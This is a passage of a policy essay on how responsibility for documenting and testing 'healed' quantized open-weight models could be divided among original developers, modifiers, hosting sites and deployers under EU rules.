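A developer could write a stricter licence that requires every modifier to publish a record, but it might then lose its open-source exemption in Europe. The Commission accepts only limited conditions on use and redistribution, such as crediting the original creators or sharing changes on the same terms, along with proportionate safety terms that restrict dangerous uses. Its guidelines do not settle whether a licence could require modifiers to describe their changes. That requirement resembles attribution, but requiring particular tests would go further. The developer would also have to enforce the licence, and it may have little reason to pursue a volunteer whose model has a few dozen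 downloads.

### Who should do what

The original developer is the party that knows best what healing should preserve, because it has the safety data, knows which behaviour it intended and has already tested the source model. But it usually does not know who is healing its model or on what data. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that would let a developer predict how much a given amount of finetuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Holding the developer responsible for every derivative would mean judging it on other people's choices, and could discourage it from releasing weights.

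It is more reasonable to expect the developer to provide a reference point. It can publish hashes of the exact weights it tested, the system prompt and chat format it used, and the model's answers to a standard set of prompts.

Whoever modifies the model should be mainly responsible for the record, because only they know the corpus, the settings and the order of the steps, and often nobody else has the compressed weights from before healing. If they delete those weights, it may become impossible to separate the effects of healing from those of compression.

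Hosting sites are in a good position to make records common. They can add a "healed" label, ask for the record when somebody uploads a model, and display "not tested" where results are missing. But under the Commission's guidelines, a model's provider is the person who develops and uploads it, not the site that hosts it, and a host cannot know what data that person trained on.

A host could also check for healing that the publisher has not declared. Plain rounding leaves most weights within about half a step of their original values, so if the weights in a file labelled "quantized" have moved much further, the host has reason to ask the publisher why. Larger changes would not prove retraining, since some quantization methods also adjust weights. The check would also miss some retrained models, because light training can move weights by less than a step.

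The deployer, the company that puts the model into a product, knows its users and can test the model with the real system prompt and tools, so it should always run those tests. It is poorly placed to do the rest because it usually has neither the corpus nor the intermediate weights, and a hundred deployers testing the same file would repeat the same work.

European law also leaves a gap in the documentation that deployers receive. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model must obtain the model's technical documentation and take its known limitations into account. If the model is a healed derivative below the threshold, nobody is required to document the healing, so the company may receive only the original developer's documents, which describe different weights.

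Placing the main duty on modifiers would add work for volunteers, who publish many derivatives without pay. Some might stop publishing, and others might call a healed model "quantized" to avoid the paperwork. However, the record itself takes little work, because the training program's settings file already contains most of the entries and a script could copy them. Testing takes more effort, so volunteers should be free to write "not tested", which is still more informative than an empty model card.

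The duty to test can grow with a model's use. A hosting site could require only the record at upload and ask for a short test once a model passes, say, 10,000 downloads a month. Companies should test before release whatever the download count, because they sell or promote the result. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. Its definition of supplying a model on the market covers only commercial activity, which includes models that a company gives away, so a hobbyist may fall outside it.

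Download limits leave some users unprotected, because a rarely downloaded model can still run inside a hospital or a bank. In such cases, the deployer has to do any missing testing. If the record is marked "not tested", the deployer can run the short test and publish the results with the file's hash, which would spare the next deployer the work.
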